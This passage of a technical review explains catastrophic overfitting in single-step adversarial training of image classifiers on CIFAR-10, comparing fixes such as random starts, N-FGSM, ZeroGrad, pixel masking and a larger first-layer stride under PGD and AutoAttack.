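# Cheap changes that stop catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training, and how robust the resulting models are

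## Fast adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training makes an image classifier resistant to adversarial examples, which are images deliberately changed so that they look the same to a person but the classifier puts them in the wrong class. It generates these examples while the network trains and updates the network on them. The standard version builds each example in many small steps, which multiplies the computation needed for training. Fast adversarial training reduces this computation by building each example in a single step.

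Partway through fast adversarial training, the network can lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks, often within one pass over the data, while it still withstands the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast methods under common rules, still describes it as a central obstacle for these methods and calls multi-step training the de facto standard. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, reported that some very simple changes prevent it: setting some input pixels to zero before computing the attack, using a larger stride in the network's first convolution, using smooth activation functions, or penalizing the first layer's weights.

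### The attacks and the training objective

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change each number by at most ε, the perturbation budget, which is usually 8/255. This is eight levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

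A network trained without adversarial examples has no defence even at this small budget. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, this way. It classified 94.0% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

One explanation is that networks behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has thousands of inputs, a slight shift of each one in the unfavourable direction adds up to a large change in the output, although no single input has moved far. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) put this view forward and derived from it the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which computes the perturbation δ in one step:

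δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output for image x moves away from the correct label y, and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. In an early test, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

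Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the objective that the field still uses:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The budget ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Solving the inner problem exactly for a deep network would take too much computation, so in practice the trainer uses an attack to approximate the solution. The network's robustness then depends on how close that attack comes to the true maximum.

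FGSM is the crudest substitute. Mądry and colleagues used Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π clips the result so that it stays within ε of the original image. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss. PGD-10 is the attack with ten steps. PGD-50-10 takes fifty steps from each of ten random starts, and an image counts as robust only if all ten attempts fail.

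### What the extra steps cost

Each attack step computes a gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Updating the weights on the finished adversarial examples takes one more of each. Single-step training therefore takes two forward and two backward passes per batch of images, while PGD-10 training takes eleven of each, 5.5 times as many.

Measured training times are nearly proportional to the number of passes through the network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, timed both methods on one graphics card. An epoch, or one run through the training images, took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with PGD-7. PGD-7 therefore took 4.1 times as long, with four times as many passes (eight against two).

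Their headline comparison was much more dramatic, with FGSM training reaching 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, against about 83 hours for the original PGD recipe. But most of that gap came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which speed up multi-step training too. With the same improvements, PGD-7 reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, since it needed only 10 epochs where FGSM needed 15. Single-step training itself is therefore only a few times faster, which still matters to anyone training large networks or many of them.

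### The collapse in one measured run

Before 2020, most researchers regarded FGSM training as ineffective because the networks it produced failed against PGD. In Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM run, the network became reasonably robust, then lost that robustness within a couple of epochs. It ended with 85.2% clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images classified correctly, and 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting and found that starting the attack from a random point could prevent it at this budget.

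They also tried the obvious fix of stopping training as soon as PGD accuracy drops. This kept 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended midway.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the collapse in more detail. They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs and computed their statistics on the test set. The collapse came around epoch 23.

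| Quantity on the test set | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, one step was almost as effective as many, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. Afterwards, the two attacks perturbed images in nearly unrelated directions. FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%, while networks trained this way ended with an average clean accuracy of 85.2% over five runs, so the one-step perturbation no longer reduced accuracy. From that point the network was in effect training on clean images, but someone monitoring only its training loss or its accuracy under FGSM would have seen an improvement.

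Later experiments reproduced the pattern with other schedules. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18 networks with plain FGSM for 100 epochs, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Under Pan's working definition, a run has collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

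### Why a single step stops working

FGSM is an exact solution of the inner problem in one special case. Suppose the loss is linear everywhere within the budget around an image. Then

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇ₓ L · δ

and the last term is a sum with one product for each pixel value. Each product is largest when that entry of δ has the same sign as the slope and the full size ε. This is precisely the FGSM perturbation, and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. PGD could do no better, however many steps it took.

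The argument no longer holds if the slopes change within the budget. FGSM uses the gradient only at the original image, then moves the whole distance in one step, so it can pass over a point that the network misclassifies and land on one it classifies correctly.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how far the loss departs from linearity. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average of

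cos( ∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η) )

where η is random noise drawn uniformly from within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction throughout the neighbourhood. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the slope a short distance away. In their ResNet-18 it started at about 0.85 in the untrained network, which helps to explain why FGSM training works at first, and the fall from 0.95 to 0.05 coincided with the loss of PGD accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion went on to turn the measure into a training penalty, GradAlign.

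Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, classified points along the line from an image to its FGSM example. A collapsed network classified the original image and the full-size FGSM example correctly but misclassified some points between them, so a smaller perturbation could fool it when the larger one did not. This explains why the network has high accuracy against FGSM but low accuracy against PGD. FGSM tests only the end of the line, while PGD moves in small steps and can stop in the vulnerable interval. Consistent with this, the average size of the PGD perturbations shrank as the network collapsed.

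Kim and colleagues measured the effect on images that the network classified correctly both untouched and after the full step. They checked 100 intermediate points per image and counted the share of images that the network misclassified at one or more of them. In a 200-epoch run of single-step training with random starts, this share rose at epoch 22, just as PGD accuracy fell. Around epoch 45 the share returned to zero and robustness recovered, which shows that a first collapse can be temporary. After about epoch 71 the share rose again and robustness collapsed, this time for the rest of the run. Because the two quantities moved together in both directions, this is better evidence of a link than one shared jump would be, though it doesn't explain what makes the surface bend in the first place.

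### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

After a collapse, the network resists FGSM because its gradients no longer lead the attack to effective perturbations. This is called gradient masking, and it can make other weak attacks fail too. Pan tested collapsing networks with a three-step PGD attack and measured robust accuracy rising to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the same networks. Wong and colleagues found that a five-step attack on a single batch of training images was enough to detect the collapses they encountered. These two results don't establish a safe number of steps, and a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

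Even a fifty-step attack, PGD-50, can overestimate a model's robustness. Pan also trained networks with a more elaborate single-step method, and two of the runs collapsed. The resulting models had 25.6% and 24.6% robust accuracy under PGD-50, but only 7.6% and 7.5% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack after tracing why PGD overestimates robustness. One cause is PGD's fixed step size, which doesn't suit every network. Another is its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They demonstrated this problem by dividing one network's outputs by a constant, which made PGD far more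 effective without changing any of the network's predicted classes.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, using cross-entropy;
- the same procedure aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
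- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack in the suite. The last attack doesn't use gradients, so it helps detect gradient masking. Users have no parameters to tune, so they can't weaken the test of their own defence, deliberately or by accident, by choosing bad settings. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10% lower. They proposed the suite as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every weakness.

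### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Long adversarial training also causes a slower decline in test robustness, which affects multi-step training too. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs. Its test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though robustness on the training images kept improving.

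In robust overfitting, a model resists the same attack better on training images than on test images, so checking the training images alone cannot reveal the problem. Catastrophic overfitting leaves a model able to resist a weak attack but not a strong one, and a strong enough attack exposes this even on the training images. Either can occur without the other. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, the collapse disappeared, but the error under attack still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training. A fix for the collapse will therefore not necessarily stop the slow decline, and results can differ by several percentage points between the best checkpoint and the last.

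### The set-up of the 2022 study

Li and colleagues tested their changes mainly in one setup, a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. This network is a variant of ResNet-18 that applies normalisation and activation before each convolution. Its default activation function was ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They used random flips and crops, but no extra data or label smoothing. Training lasted 110 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105.

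They evaluated the last checkpoint, the weights at the end of training. This is a hard test for single-step methods because a run cannot avoid a collapse by stopping early. Robust overfitting has less time to develop, since training continues for only ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, compared with a hundred in the work of Rice and colleagues. Under these conditions, plain FGSM training collapsed at epoch 11 and finished with 0.0% accuracy under PGD-50-10.

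The multi-step reference, PGD-10 training with the same network and schedule, scored 82.6% on clean images, 51.9% under PGD-50-10 and 48.2% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger suite, and it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points more than PGD-50-10 even though this model had not collapsed.

Li and colleagues describe their margins of error as coming from three robustness evaluations of the last checkpoint. The margin for the reference model is 0.07 points under PGD-50-10, but separately trained networks can differ by much more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with PGD-10 on the same data and at the same budget, and the networks' PGD-50-10 accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.79 points. A lead of half a point in the 2022 results could therefore easily be chance.

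## Random noise and masked pixels at the start of the attack

The first cheap fix for catastrophic overfitting changed only the point from which the attack begins. Plain FGSM computes the gradient at the clean image. In random-start FGSM, Wong and colleagues add noise to the image first and compute the gradient there. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw a starting perturbation η, with each entry uniform between −ε and ε.
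2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Take a step of size α along the sign of that gradient, and clip the result so that no entry exceeds ε: δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)) ).
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

The noise adds almost nothing to the cost. In their tests, 30 epochs took about 12 minutes with or without it.

The idea came from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that also takes single steps but produces networks that withstand PGD. It reuses the perturbation from one batch as the starting point for the next. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation computed for one set of images should suit another, so they suspected that any start other than zero would help. Their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs, support this:

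| Start of the attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

They recommended a step of 10/255, or 1.25ε. In a finer sweep, robustness rose with the step size up to that value, and runs with steps above 11/255 ended with 0% robustness.

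Geometry partly explains the collapse at 16/255. A pixel that starts between −ε and ε and then moves by 2ε always reaches or passes the edge of the budget, so clipping puts it at −ε or ε. The perturbation then has the same form as one from plain FGSM. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to cover the whole budget, because a network trained only on full-size changes can learn to resist those without resisting smaller ones. PGD perturbations against Wong and colleagues' collapsed network often moved pixels by less than ε, consistent with Kim and colleagues' measurements.

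### The length of the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained networks with PGD-10 but set every pixel of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε, so training never included changes of intermediate size. Over five runs, these networks reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Networks can therefore become robust without training on intermediate changes.

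They proposed that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. Length here means the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Plain FGSM moves each of the d pixel values by ε, so its perturbation has length ε√d. With a random start, the noise and the step partly cancel at some pixels. Their lemma gives an upper limit on the expected length for any step size α between 0 and 2ε:

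E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

The expression under the second root is the average squared change of one pixel. Suppose the recommended step of 1.25ε moves the pixel upwards. If the noise has put the pixel above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5% of the time, the step carries it past ε and clipping returns it to ε. These cases contribute 0.625ε² to the average. Otherwise the pixel ends between 0.25ε and ε, which contributes another 0.164ε². The total is 0.789ε², whose square root is about 0.89ε, or 7.1/255 per pixel at ε = 8/255. With thousands of pixels, the true expected length is very close to this limit. At α = 2ε the formula gives exactly ε², so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. The run with the 16/255 step collapsed at this setting.

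Length matters because FGSM treats the loss as linear. The next term in the expansion of the loss around the image depends on its curvature:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓ L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives. FGSM ignores the last term, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so cutting the length to 0.89 of its full value while keeping the direction fixed reduces this error by about a fifth. The expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error directly on 512 test images. They took perturbations that moved every pixel by 8/255, set growing fractions of the entries to zero, and compared the actual loss with the linear prediction. The prediction became more accurate as the length fell, even though the largest entry stayed at 8/255. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained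 networks.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as a random start. A step of 7/255 gives nearly the same length without randomness. Networks trained this way reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain FGSM at the full 8/255. The difference between the first two is well within the variation over five runs.

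All three figures come from training with early stopping, so they show how robust each network became before any collapse. Two other experiments suggest that a short step also prevents collapse. Rice and colleagues saw it disappear when they reduced the step to 7/255. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports no collapse in plain FGSM training with a step of 4/255. But a short step limits what the network can learn, because the training examples never reach the outer part of the budget that an attacker may use.

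### Where the random start fails

A random start only slightly raises the perturbation budget that training can use without catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the limit from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%.

Long training is also a risk, even at 8/255. Kim and colleagues' 200-epoch run collapsed despite its random starts. Small differences in the set-up can evidently decide the outcome too. Li and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 110 epochs and got 45.4% under PGD-50-10, but Jia and colleagues, who also trained for 110 epochs, report 0.0% for the original method. In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues used the same kind of start with what they call an appropriate step size and got 44.1% under a 50-step PGD attack.

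The kind of noise made little difference in that comparison. Normal noise, uniform noise, and a start that moves each pixel by either +ε/2 or −ε/2 all scored between 44.0% and 44.2%, as expected if the noise only shortens the perturbation. An experiment by Wong and colleagues on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, fits this explanation less well. They trained ten networks with each of four combinations of start and step, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative lengths come from the formula above and similar arithmetic for the ±ε/2 starts, assuming the step's direction is independent of the noise.

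| Start | Step | Length relative to plain FGSM | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.71 | 34.6 ± 36.1% |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 0.79 | 26.5 ± 32.5% |
| Uniform | ε/2 | 0.66 | 72.9 ± 10.4% |
| Uniform | ε | 0.82 | 86.2 ± 0.8% |

The longest perturbation gave the highest and most consistent accuracy, but the type of start mattered far more than the length. The budget was nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so even a shortened step may have gone well beyond the region where the loss is close to linear.

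### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

A more direct challenge to the length account came from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*. Their method, N-FGSM, prevents the collapse with perturbations that are longer than those of plain FGSM. It draws noise from a range twice as wide as the budget and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

x′ = x + η, with each entry of η uniform between −2ε and 2ε

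x_adv = x′ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y))

The network then trains on x_adv without clipping. At ε = 8/255, a pixel can end up as far as 24/255 from its original value, three times as far as the attacker may move it.

De Jorge and colleagues justify not clipping around the clean image by treating the noise as data augmentation, a routine alteration of the training images like a random crop. The attack then starts from the augmented image, so there is no reason to measure its budget from the clean one. Clipping around the clean image can also cancel the FGSM step. Suppose the noise moves a pixel by +14/255 and the FGSM step pushes it further up. Clipping returns the pixel to +8/255, where it would have ended without the step. In their measurements with clipping, the FGSM step contributed less to the final perturbation, and robustness fell as the noise grew stronger.

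Even without clipping, training still collapsed in some settings when the noise was weak, but a noise range of 2ε prevented this in most experiments. The method uses the same amount of compute as plain FGSM, and in tests it matched or exceeded GradAlign with about a third of the compute.

N-FGSM's perturbations have an average length of about 12/255 per pixel, compared with 7/255 for the random start. Noise between −2ε and 2ε has a mean square of 4ε²/3, and a step of ε unrelated to the noise adds ε², for a total of 7ε²/3 and a square root of 1.53ε. Length also fails to explain the collapse when it is measured from the noisy image, where the trainer computes the gradient. N-FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε from there, exactly as plain FGSM does from the clean image, but only plain FGSM collapses.

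Avoiding the collapse therefore doesn't require a short perturbation. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise changes the network instead. In their plots of the loss around a test image at the end of training, the surface was nearly as regular for N-FGSM as for GradAlign, but badly distorted for plain and random-start FGSM. The two explanations are compatible, because a shorter step stays within the region where the loss is nearly linear, and training on very noisy images may make that region larger.

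### ZeroGrad: dropping the smallest gradient components

FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, however much the loss depends on it. When the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel is close to zero, a tiny change in the network's weights can reverse the slope's sign and move the pixel from one end of the allowed range to the other. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argued that these unstable pixels cause catastrophic overfitting. Robust networks tend to have many input slopes near zero, which would explain why it happens late in training.

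Their remedy starts from random noise, as in random-start FGSM, and computes the gradient. It then sets the gradient entries with the smallest absolute values in each image to zero (the lowest 35% for CIFAR-10). The pixels with zeroed entries keep their random noise, while the others take a step of 2ε and are clipped back to the edge of the budget. This weakens the attack only a little because, in the linear approximation FGSM uses, each pixel's contribution to the rise in loss is proportional to the absolute value of its gradient entry.

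Golgooni and colleagues supported the explanation by comparing the FGSM perturbations of the same batch in consecutive epochs. In ordinary training, the perturbations and the network's weights both changed sharply at the epoch of the collapse. When they dropped the smallest 35% of the slopes, the perturbations didn't change sharply. But that network didn't collapse, so we can't tell from this comparison whether unstable signs cause the collapse or result from it.

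The method also shortens the perturbation. With a step of 2ε, 65% of the pixels end at ±ε, and the other 35% have uniform noise with a mean square of ε²/3. The root-mean-square perturbation per pixel is therefore √(0.65ε² + 0.35ε²/3) = 0.88ε, or 7.0/255 when ε = 8/255. This is almost exactly the length from random-start FGSM with the reduced step. Random-start FGSM with the same 2ε step and no zeroing has the full length of 8/255, and it collapses.

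In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, averaged over two networks, ZeroGrad and GradAlign both reached 47.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.1% for random-start FGSM and 50.0% for PGD-10 training. ZeroGrad's clean accuracy was 81.6%, 2.7 points lower than random-start FGSM's 84.3%.

Results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, also fit the length explanation. Random-start FGSM collapsed to 0.0% with a step of 1.25ε, which gives a length of 7.1/255 per pixel, but reached 23.8% with a step of ε, which gives 6.5/255. ZeroGrad reached 25.1% when it dropped 45% of the slopes, which brings the length to 6.7/255.

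Small slopes are not always unstable, so dropping all of them may weaken the attack needlessly. Golgooni and colleagues tried MultiGrad, a variant that computes the gradient from three random starts and changes only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign. It scored 47.9% on CIFAR-10, a negligible improvement that requires two extra gradient computations per batch, although these can run in parallel.

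### FGSM-Mask

Li and colleagues replaced the noise with missing pixels. Their method, FGSM-Mask, generates the attack from an incomplete copy of the image:

1. Choose a fraction of the pixels at random, and build a mask M that is 0 at those pixels and 1 everywhere else.
2. Multiply the image by the mask. The product x ⊗ M has zeros at the chosen pixels and the original values elsewhere.
3. Feed the masked image to the network and compute the gradient of the loss.
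4. Take one FGSM step: δ = α · sign(∇_{x⊗M} L(θ, x ⊗ M, y)).
5. Update the weights on the resulting adversarial example, and draw a new mask the next time.

Masking changes the image much more than the noise in random-start FGSM, which moves a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. Setting a mid-grey pixel to zero moves it by about 128, so the masked image lies far outside the perturbation budget, even further than the noisy images in N-FGSM.

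With no masked pixels, the method is identical to plain FGSM, which collapsed at epoch 11 of 110. The table shows final accuracy under PGD-50-10 for different shares of masked pixels. In the last column, each image kept the same mask throughout training.

| Share of pixels masked | New mask each time | Fixed mask per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 47.9% | 47.2% |
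| 50% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

Masks of 10% or 20% delayed the collapse until almost the end of training but did not prevent it. With a 30% mask, the accuracy curve was smooth for all 110 epochs, but a longer run might still reveal a collapse, since the 20% mask would also have looked safe if training had stopped somewhat earlier. Above the threshold, the share of masked pixels hardly matters, because the drop from 48.5% to 47.6% is close to the variation one would expect between separately trained networks.

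Masking is clearly better than a random start in the same set-up:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| FGSM-Mask, 30% | 82.4% | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| FGSM-Mask, fixed masks | 80.7% | 47.2% | 43.0% |
| PGD-10 training | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |

FGSM-Mask beats the random start by about three points under both PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. But clean accuracy falls by 3.9 points, to about the level of PGD-10 training, which is still more robust than FGSM-Mask by 3.4 points under PGD-50-10 and 4.0 under AutoAttack. The masking ratio also doesn't transfer between networks, since a larger network needed a ratio of 70% and ended up much less robust.

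### Fixed masks and fixed noise

The success of fixed masks surprised Li and colleagues, because researchers generally considered fresh randomness essential. They repeated the test with noise, keeping one noise pattern per image throughout training, and reached 45.2% accuracy under PGD-50-10, almost the same as the 45.4% with new noise each time.

These results agree with the earlier finding that a shorter FGSM step works without any noise. Golgooni and colleagues describe another explanation of the random start, from a 2020 study by a different group. That study found brief collapses even within successful random-start runs, and suggested that the noise helps the network recover from them. If it does, these results show that the noise doesn't have to be new each time.

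Fresh masks still have some advantage, since at 30% masking they prevented the collapse and fixed masks did not. Training data also still varies a lot with fixed masks, because each image has its own pattern and the random flips and crops continue. The experiments show that training can succeed without redrawing the masks, but none of them removed all randomness.

### A possible link between masking and length

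Masking might work by shortening the perturbation, as the random start appears to do. This depends on what happens to the masked pixels during the FGSM step. Suppose the trainer computes the gradient with respect to the original image x, with the mask as part of the calculation. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(θ, x ⊗ M, y) = M ⊗ ∇_{x⊗M} L(θ, x ⊗ M, y)

The mask also multiplies the gradient, so the masked pixels have zero gradient and don't move. If the other pixels move by ε, masking a share m of the pixels reduces the perturbation's L2 length to √(1 − m) of its full value. For a 30% mask this is √0.7 = 0.84, which gives a root-mean-square change of 6.7/255 per pixel when ε = 8/255.

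The formula that Li and colleagues published instead takes the gradient with respect to the masked image x ⊗ M and does not multiply the result by the mask. A pixel whose value is zero can still have a nonzero gradient, because the loss would change if the pixel became brighter. Under this formula, all pixels move and the perturbation has its full length. The two versions could differ by a single line of code. The idea that masking shortens the perturbation is therefore only a hypothesis.

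The thresholds give it some support. If masked pixels stay where they are, a 20% mask gives a length of 7.2/255 and a 30% mask gives 6.7/255. With new masks, the collapse disappears between these two values, close to the 7/255 of the reduced FGSM step, the random start and ZeroGrad. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that setting some entries of a perturbation to zero makes the linear prediction more accurate, but they measured this on already trained networks and did not train any this way.

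Other results are harder to explain by perturbation length. A fixed 30% mask would produce perturbations of exactly the same length as a newly drawn one, yet the run with fixed masks collapsed. Length also doesn't explain the higher accuracy. A 50% mask would cut the length to 5.7/255, well below the 7.1/255 of the random start, but the masked network is 2.2 points more robust. When Wong and colleagues shortened the step of random-start FGSM below 10/255, robustness fell. One difference is that a small step weakens the attack at every pixel, while a mask would leave the remaining pixels with the full 8/255.

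If all the pixels do move, FGSM-Mask looks more like N-FGSM, with missing pixels as strong data augmentation. Li and colleagues note that fixed masks amount to preparing a masked dataset in advance, which suggests that the method may train the network on the masked images as well as using them to compute the attack. Their formula for δ doesn't make this clear either.

Two training runs could test whether shorter perturbations or missing pixels prevent the collapse. The first would compute the gradient on the complete image but perturb only 70% of the pixels. The second would mask the image and perturb every pixel. If only the first run avoided the collapse, the shorter perturbation would be the likely reason, and if only the second did, the missing pixels would be.

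### Cutout and dropout

Cutout, an older data augmentation technique, also removes information at random during training, by blanking out a square patch of each image. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, adding Cutout and three other augmentations to single-step training with a ±ε/2 random start. Of the other three, Mixup blends pairs of images, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and AutoAugment applies combinations of transformations such as rotations and colour changes.

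| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the baseline | 86.8% | 44.2% | 42.4% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 44.4% | 42.3% |
| Cutout | 84.9% | 46.4% | 43.8% |
| AutoAugment | 85.8% | 46.6% | 42.3% |
| CutMix | 81.1% | 49.0% | 42.9% |

Cutout gave the best result under AutoAttack, a gain of 1.4 points. CutMix looked much better under PGD-50, but nearly all of its advantage disappeared under the stronger attack.

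The baseline had not collapsed, so this experiment doesn't show whether Cutout can prevent a collapse by itself. Blanking out part of the image with Cutout made the baseline somewhat more robust and somewhat less accurate on clean images. FGSM-Mask differed from the random start in the same two ways. If the masked network trains on incomplete images, ordinary data augmentation could account for part of its three-point lead.

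Dropout sets randomly chosen activations inside the network to zero during training, and masking pixels does much the same to its input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a 2020 study by Vivek and Babu, who found that dropout on all layers, including convolutional ones, helps stabilise FGSM training. They judged the resulting robustness similar to that of random-start FGSM.

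## A larger stride in the first convolution

Li and colleagues also tested changing the network so that its first convolution moves across the image in steps of two pixels rather than one. The images and the attack stay the same.

### Kernel, stride and overlap

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products to get one number in the output, or feature map. The stride is the distance from one position to the next. PreActResNet-18 begins with a 3×3 kernel at stride 1. With a border of zeros around a 32×32 image, this kernel has 1,024 positions (32×32). At stride 2 it has 256 (16×16), and at stride 3 it has 121 (11×11).

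A larger stride also reduces the overlap between positions. At stride 1, neighbouring positions share two of their three columns, and every pixel away from the border contributes to nine positions. At stride 2, neighbours share one column, and a pixel contributes to one, two or four positions (2.25 on average). At stride 3, the positions don't overlap.

### From a transformer to a convolutional network

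The idea came from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers with a linear layer, and combine information across patches using attention. Li and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, the Compact Vision Transformer, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Its robust accuracy rose smoothly at ε = 8/255, and at 16/255 it fluctuated more but did not collapse.

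They conjectured that the patches were responsible. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size, which was 4 in this transformer. Convolutional networks normally use a stride smaller than the kernel, so their positions overlap. Enlarging the first stride makes a convolutional network more like a transformer in this respect. (Transformers also use a smoother activation function, GELU, which suggested a separate change.)

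In the standard set-up, the network with stride 1 collapsed and the networks with strides 2 and 3 did not. Stride 2 gave the highest robustness, with 47.2% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 44.4% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 83.1%. Compared with FGSM-Mask, it was 1.3 points worse under PGD-50-10 but 0.2 points better under AutoAttack, so the two methods are about equally robust. PGD-10 training was still ahead by 4.7 points under PGD-50-10 and 3.8 under AutoAttack. Stride 2 also prevented the collapse on a much wider network, but not at ε = 16/255.

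These results count against a simple version of the conjecture. The best network still had overlapping positions, and removing all overlap with stride 3 made it less robust.

A later study, *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why changing a single early layer could matter so much. Lin, Yu and colleagues made random changes to the weights of individual layers in a PreActResNet-18 and measured the effect on the loss. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. When the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted.

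### Other effects of the change

A stride of 2 halves the width and height of every feature map that follows. To keep the final map at its original size, Li and colleagues also reduced the stride of one intermediate convolution. The modified network therefore differs from the original in at least two layers, and all the layers between them work at a lower resolution.

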